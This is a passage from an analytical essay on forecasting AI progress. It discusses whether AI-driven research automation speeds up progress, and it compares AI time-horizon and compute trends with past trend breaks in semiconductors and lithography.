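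He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings changed his view of the first link most, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought far more useful labor than he expected. He raised his estimate of the last link a little, because some of the speedup seems to have come from progress being easier than people had thought.

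The middle link is the least certain, because experiments need chips as well as researchers. The most extreme view is that extra labor hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic counts against that view, but he finds a moderate version more plausible, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace. The table below shows why the doubling does not test this version. The middle column uses Cotra's square root, and the last column assumes that a third of a project's original time is spent waiting for experiments, a wait that faster researchers cannot shorten.

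| Speedup of research labor | Progress under the square-root rule | Progress if a third of the time is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.5× |
| 100× | 10× | 2.9× |

At a fourfold speedup the two assumptions give the same answer, but one allows unlimited acceleration and the other stops at three times the original pace. We can't tell them apart from early growth, just as we can't tell where an S-curve will level off from its first half. Davidson's suggested limit is higher than the one in this example, so it would take even longer to appear.

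Some algorithms may also work only at very large scale, and researchers could not discover those without ever larger training runs. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which Davidson considers slight evidence against this possibility, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way". In an earlier version of his post, he expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration did not sustain itself.

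Chips went through a similar loop. Engineers have used computers to design chips for more than fifty years. The circuit simulator SPICE, which the University of California, Berkeley released in 1973, let them test a circuit before building it, and later software placed millions of transistors that nobody could have arranged by hand. Each generation of chips made these programs faster. Yet Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers needed for each doubling of density rose 18-fold.

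Suppose each doubling takes g times as much research effort as the one before, and the better technology lets the same people do m times as much research. With the same number of people, the next doubling then takes g/m times as long. If m is larger than g, progress accelerates without any more people. For chips, g/m was about 1.15 even with help from computers, so companies had to keep hiring to stay on the trend. Computers took over calculation and layout, but people still had to invent new materials and run experiments in factories.

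AI could have a larger m than design software did, because it can write programs, propose ideas and analyze results. Its g is also uncertain, and could rise quickly if the easier improvements run out. METR's findings suggest that m has been large at Anthropic over the past year. Researchers could show that the loop sustains itself only if the pace kept rising while staff and computing power for experiments stayed about the same, and no leading developer has held either steady.

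## Warning signs before past breaks, and whether AI shows them

A forecaster who extends an AI trend needs a way to tell when it is about to change. Six past trend breaks, four in chips and two in AI, show how much warning to expect. For each break, the table gives the first sign specific enough to suggest a date.

| Quantity | Forecast | What sustained the trend | What changed it | First useful sign | Lead time |
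|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | doubling every year (1965) | finer features, larger chips, less wasted space | almost no wasted space left, 1975 | Moore's breakdown of the growth, 1975 | none |
| Chip generations | one every three years (1994) | competition and shared research | faster development, two-year steps from about 1997 | SEMATECH's two-year goal, 1992 | 5 years |
| Clock speed | 28.8 GHz in 2016 (2001) | faster transistors, shorter clock cycles, lower voltage | heat, 2004 | clock cycles near their minimum length, 2000 | 4 years |
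| Transistor density (Intel) | doubling every two years (1975) | finer lithography | costly multiple patterning, about 2015 | EUV missed its first date, 2006 | 9 years |
| Training compute | doubling every 3.4 months (2018) | rising spending | developers spent less than the trend required, 2018 | Carey's cost estimates, 2018 | none |
| AI time horizons | doubling every seven months (2025) | more compute, better algorithms | reinforcement learning, 2024 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | none |

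These lead times look more definite in hindsight than they were. The first depends on when the break happened. Moore expected the gains from clever design to last another four or five years, according to Semiconductor Digest, but the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* puts the first slowdown at about 1972, three years before he revised his forecast. Time horizons were already growing faster when METR published the seven-month doubling trend.

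### Six signs of a slowdown

The next table shows how long before each slowdown six possible signs appeared, and whether AI shows them in 2026.

| Sign | Clock speed (2004) | Density (about 2015) | Training compute (2018) | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source of growth near its limit | 4 years | 7 years | no | yes, for compute |
| More requirements without known solutions | 3 years | always present | no public list | no public list |
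| Rising cost or effort per doubling | over 10 years | 10 years or more | 6 years | yes |
| Missed delivery dates | at the break | 9 years | no | not clearly |
| Fewer companies able to continue | no | over 10 years | no | no |
| A new measure replaces a stalled one | at the break | 4 years | no | partly |

The most precise warning about clock speed was that one source of its growth, reducing the number of gate delays in each clock cycle, was nearly used up. *Clock Rate versus IPC* (Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, 2000) reported that this number had fallen from 53 in Intel's processors in 1992 to 15 in 2000. (Its counts are lower than the roadmap's because it used a slower standard gate.) A 64-bit addition takes at least 5.5 delays, and according to the paper even eight per cycle would be difficult to reach. If the number had kept falling at the same rate, it would have reached eight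 in 2004, the year clock speeds stalled.

The roadmap assumed cycles of less than six gate delays, and Agarwal and colleagues called its clock speeds "highly unlikely". Assuming cycles of 16 delays, they calculated 5 GHz for 2014, compared with the roadmap's 13.5 GHz. Intel's fast desktop chip of 2016 ran at 4.2 GHz. Their estimate was close partly by luck, because it started too low and then grew too fast. They expected clock speeds to keep rising by 12 to 17% a year, but speeds hardly rose. According to *The Revolution Inside the Box*, researchers in 2000 were studying the consequences of faster clocks, such as signals that needed many cycles to cross a chip, when a more fundamental problem stopped clock speeds from rising.

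AI training compute shows the same warning sign, because developers can't keep shortening number formats, lengthening training runs and taking a larger share of the world's chips. But the 2018 slowdown happened without this sign, well before developers ran out of money. Better algorithms have no known limit of this kind, so the sign is less useful for predicting what models will be able to do.

Technical requirements without known solutions are a poor guide to when a trend will break, because engineers usually solved the ones listed in the semiconductor roadmap. The 2001 edition's warning about power limits was more useful because it quantified the problem. AI has no comparable public list of unsolved requirements.

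Rising cost preceded all three slowdowns, but the lead time ranged from six years to several decades. Mack reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that the cost of processing an area of silicon had risen about 10% a year for a decade, after staying almost flat for much longer. Transistors still became cheaper because each one took up 25% less area every year. If processing costs kept rising 10% a year, transistors would stop getting cheaper once density took longer than about seven years to double. Mack thought people might look back on 2015 as the turning point, but TSMC's transistors probably still became slightly cheaper as late as its 3 nm generation.

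A trend can survive rising costs if revenue rises too. *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Cross's 2016 report for The Economist, cites one analyst's estimate that an advanced chip factory cost $7 billion and would cost over $16 billion by the 5 nm generation. Intel's revenue in 2015 was only 2% higher than in 2011. AI costs are also rising sharply, but the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew more than fourfold in 2025. Forecasters should worry more if revenue stalls while the cost of the next model keeps rising.

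Missed dates gave a long warning before the chip-density trend broke. One expert told Cross that the roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade, with innovations arriving years late or never. Intel's first 14 nm chips were nearly a year late in 2014. By contrast, Intel canceled its 4 GHz chip only when the clock-speed trend was already ending. AI developers rarely publish dates for future models, so outsiders would see delays mainly in chips and data centers. METR's time horizons are well ahead of their original trend.

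The number of chip industry companies fell long before growth in transistor density slowed. *FAB Expectations*, published by the optics and photonics society SPIE, counts 20 or more makers of lithography machines in the early 1980s, but only three makers of the most advanced machines by 2008. Clock speed stalled without such a decline. In AI, a few developers are taking a growing share of the world's chips, but no leading developer has given up building larger models because of the cost, the way GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm chips.

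A change in what people measure is harder to interpret. After clock speeds stalled, the industry began counting cores, and many researchers expected chips to have hundreds or thousands of them. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013) warned in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* that power would limit this trend too. AI researchers have similarly moved from pretraining loss and model size toward time horizons and run-time compute. Some of this shift resembles the move to cores, because GPT-5 reportedly took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But METR replaced its tasks because models had become too good at them, not because progress had stalled.

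### False alarms about Moore's law

A warning sign is useful only if it rarely appears when no break follows. Predictions of the end of Moore's law did badly by that test. A Microsoft executive joked to Cross that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. SPIE repeats a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. Intel's Mark Bohr predicted that Moore's law would end in ten years, and added that the end was "still 10 years away", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

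The predictions about lithography rested on real physics. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, explains how experts calculated the limit in 1977. The smallest feature that a lens can print is

smallest feature = k₁ · wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the light-sensitive coating and the rest of the process. Experts put k₁ at 1 and thought that wavelengths below about 240 nanometers would be impractical. A larger NA would print finer features, but it also reduces the depth of focus, which is how far the silicon surface can be from the ideal plane before the image blurs:

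depth of focus = k₂ · wavelength / NA²

With k₂ at 0.5, the depth of focus is 0.5/NA times the smallest feature. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the smallest feature, which limited NA to about 0.167. That made the smallest feature 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nanometers. Many experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

Engineers eventually improved every term. The table compares the 1977 assumptions with what optical lithography could do in a single exposure by about 2008.

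| | Assumed limit in 1977 | About 2008 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 240 nm | 193 nm | 1.2× |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8.1× |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 3.9× |
| Smallest feature | 1,440 nm | 37 nm | 39× |

Shorter wavelengths contributed least to going beyond the predicted limit, though they had seemed the only practical way forward. The limit on numerical aperture (NA) came partly from the mirrors in the leading machines of the time. Machines with glass lenses replaced those machines, and Nikon and Canon learned to make much larger lenses. The rest of the limit came from the depth of focus that factories required. Once factories controlled their processes well enough to accept a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature, the same formula allowed an NA of 0.5. Later machines put water between the lens and the silicon, which raised NA above 1.

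Henderson criticized these predictions but also reported a new one, that optical lithography would reach its limit at 200 nanometers and be replaced within three or four years. The industry passed 180 nanometers with optical machines in 1999. By 2016 it was using several exposures to print features a twentieth of the light's wavelength. Flagello, of Nikon's American research company, wrote in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that "nobody predicted this".

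In the mid-1990s the National Academies expected chip features to start shrinking more slowly about a decade later, at 125 nanometers. They thought lithography would become too difficult and factories too expensive, so features would take 12 years to halve in size instead of six. Chip makers reached 130 nanometers in 2001 and then sped up. The National Academies also greatly overestimated the number of transistors per chip, because they assumed that chips would keep getting larger and that designers would pack transistors much more tightly. Even with the slowdown they predicted, they expected a trillion transistors on one chip before 2020, but Nvidia's main data-center processor had 80 billion in 2022.

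Some warnings were about the transistor itself. In 1971 Carver Mead calculated that once the insulator under the gate thinned to about 5 nanometers, too much current would leak through it. Gargini recounts that lower voltages and other workarounds let engineers make it thinner than that, but by the late 1990s, extending the trend gave a thickness of zero by 2005. Moore had been asking since 1991 what the industry would do about the problem. Factories began using a replacement insulator in 2007, 36 years after Mead's calculation.

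Moore made a milder version of the same mistake. In 2003, according to eWeek, he predicted that existing methods would reach 30 nanometers and last another eight to twelve years, but they lasted about fifteen. He also warned that power leakage was increasing, about a year before it helped end the growth in clock speed.

### Why real obstacles gave the wrong dates

The experts of 1977 knew the right formula but treated two of its three terms as fixed. The limits on those terms came from the machines and habits of the time, so engineers could change them. Clock speed was different because every way around the heat limit was also running out. When one source of growth runs out, a forecaster should therefore ask what could replace it. For example, a shortage of electric power would directly limit training compute, but better algorithms could still improve the models.

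Warnings can also attract the funding needed to remove an obstacle. The roadmap helped governments and companies direct research toward a new gate insulator. But such investments can fail, as when IBM spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which never replaced optical machines. Pease concludes from such programs that a new technology must be ten times better to displace an established one.

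Predicted dates for lithography's limits were also less accurate because lithography improved slowly. Feature sizes halved every six years, so a 39-fold error in the estimated smallest size put the date off by about 32 years. For AI training compute, the same error would put it off by only 2.3 years. Warnings about AI's physical limits should therefore be much better timed than those about lithography, provided growth stays fast. Engineers will also have far less time to work around each limit. They had decades to replace the gate insulator, but power plants and transmission lines can take longer to build than AI compute takes to grow a hundredfold.

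### What might warn of faster progress

All six signs describe something running out, so they could not have been used to predict the faster chip generations of the 1990s or the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. Both changes began when people adopted a new way of working. SEMATECH and Intel had set two-year goals before the published roadmap included them. In AI, the new method was reinforcement learning on reasoning, and o1's large gain on competition mathematics was immediate evidence that the old trend did not account for something.

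Forecasters can watch for ambitious schedules at companies able to carry them out, and for new methods whose first results are far above the old trend. Both signs produce false alarms, because companies miss many of the goals they announce and a large gain on one benchmark may not extend to other tasks.

Recognizing an upward break can improve a forecast even after the break has happened. In August 2025, a forecaster who started from GPT-5's 2.3-hour horizon and used Greenblatt's new estimate of a 135-day doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for November 2026. Using the seven-month doubling time instead would have given about 10 hours. The measured horizon was about 40 hours.

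Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most important leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that planners stop assuming slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. At METR's current doubling time, the 50% horizon would reach two work weeks around March 2027. AI would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, so this would only partly meet the first condition. Outsiders can't check the second, because developers don't measure automation in a standard way or publish enough data.

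Time horizons could also rise faster without any change in the pace of research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI ever reaches that level, the curve must bend upward first. An upward bend in horizons alone is therefore weaker evidence of faster research than a similar bend in several unrelated measures.

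### Extending the line or modeling its causes

Forecasters disagree about whether to extend a trend line or to model what drives it. The time-horizon model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, shows how the second approach works. The horizon depends on A · C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, which improves with the compute spent on experiments, E:

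dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The constant β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of E. If the horizon is proportional to (A · C)^γ, and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, then

growth rate of the horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Past data give the coefficient of g, so the forecaster only has to predict compute. If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

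Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether horizons follow a power law in compute. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share a training method. One slope fitted both families fairly well, but the curves flattened slightly for the largest models. This result supports the link between compute and horizons, but it is not evidence about how algorithms improve.

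Defenders of trend extrapolation reply that a similar model of chip progress, built in 1990, would have been less accurate than simply extending the trend. Its builders would probably have included the supposed limits of optical lithography, and few of them could have foreseen how extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would develop. In one informal comparison, transistor counts up to 2010 tracked calendar time more closely than the industry's revenue and investment. One explanation is that many influences push a trend up or down and roughly cancel out, unless one of them becomes very large.

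That comparison is weak evidence that investment doesn't matter. Cumulative investment fitted the chip data almost as well as time did, just as Wright's law and Moore's law fitted past costs about equally well. If a collapse in investment would break the trend, a smaller cut should at least slow it. Chips may also be a poor guide to AI, because their costs fell as manufacturers gained experience, while AI models improve largely because each one uses more compute.

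The failure of the clock speed trend gives some support to causal models, but the roadmap's clock forecast was itself a causal model, and it left out heat as a limit. The record suggests that such models are good at showing which source of growth can't continue but bad at predicting what will replace it. Moore in 1975 and Agarwal and colleagues in 2000 did well at identifying what couldn't continue, while the lithography experts failed to predict the replacement.

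The AI Futures Project combines the two approaches by starting from METR's trend, then bending it down for slower growth in compute and labor and up for AI's help with research. But many of the model's settings are guesses. In December 2025, the forecasters moved their median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because they changed how they modeled research automation and much less because of new data. METR's 2026 finding that Anthropic had sped up suggests that the earlier version may have modeled research automation more accurately, though neither date has been tested.

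A simpler combination is to extend the trend line until it reaches a limit that nobody has a realistic way around. Epoch AI estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations will be physically possible by 2030. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that limit in spring 2029. A tenfold error in the estimate would move the date by 1.4 years. Before about 2028, the limit hardly constrains the trend, so a detailed model of power and chip supply adds little to a compute forecast. After that, the forecast depends mostly on the limit.

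The two methods already give different forecasts for time horizons, because horizons have recently grown much faster than compute. A forecaster can keep both forecasts and decide in advance what evidence would favor each. If compute growth slows, the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies that horizon growth should slow in proportion, with a delay of months rather than years. If horizons keep doubling every few months for a year or two after compute growth slows, the model is missing an important source of progress.
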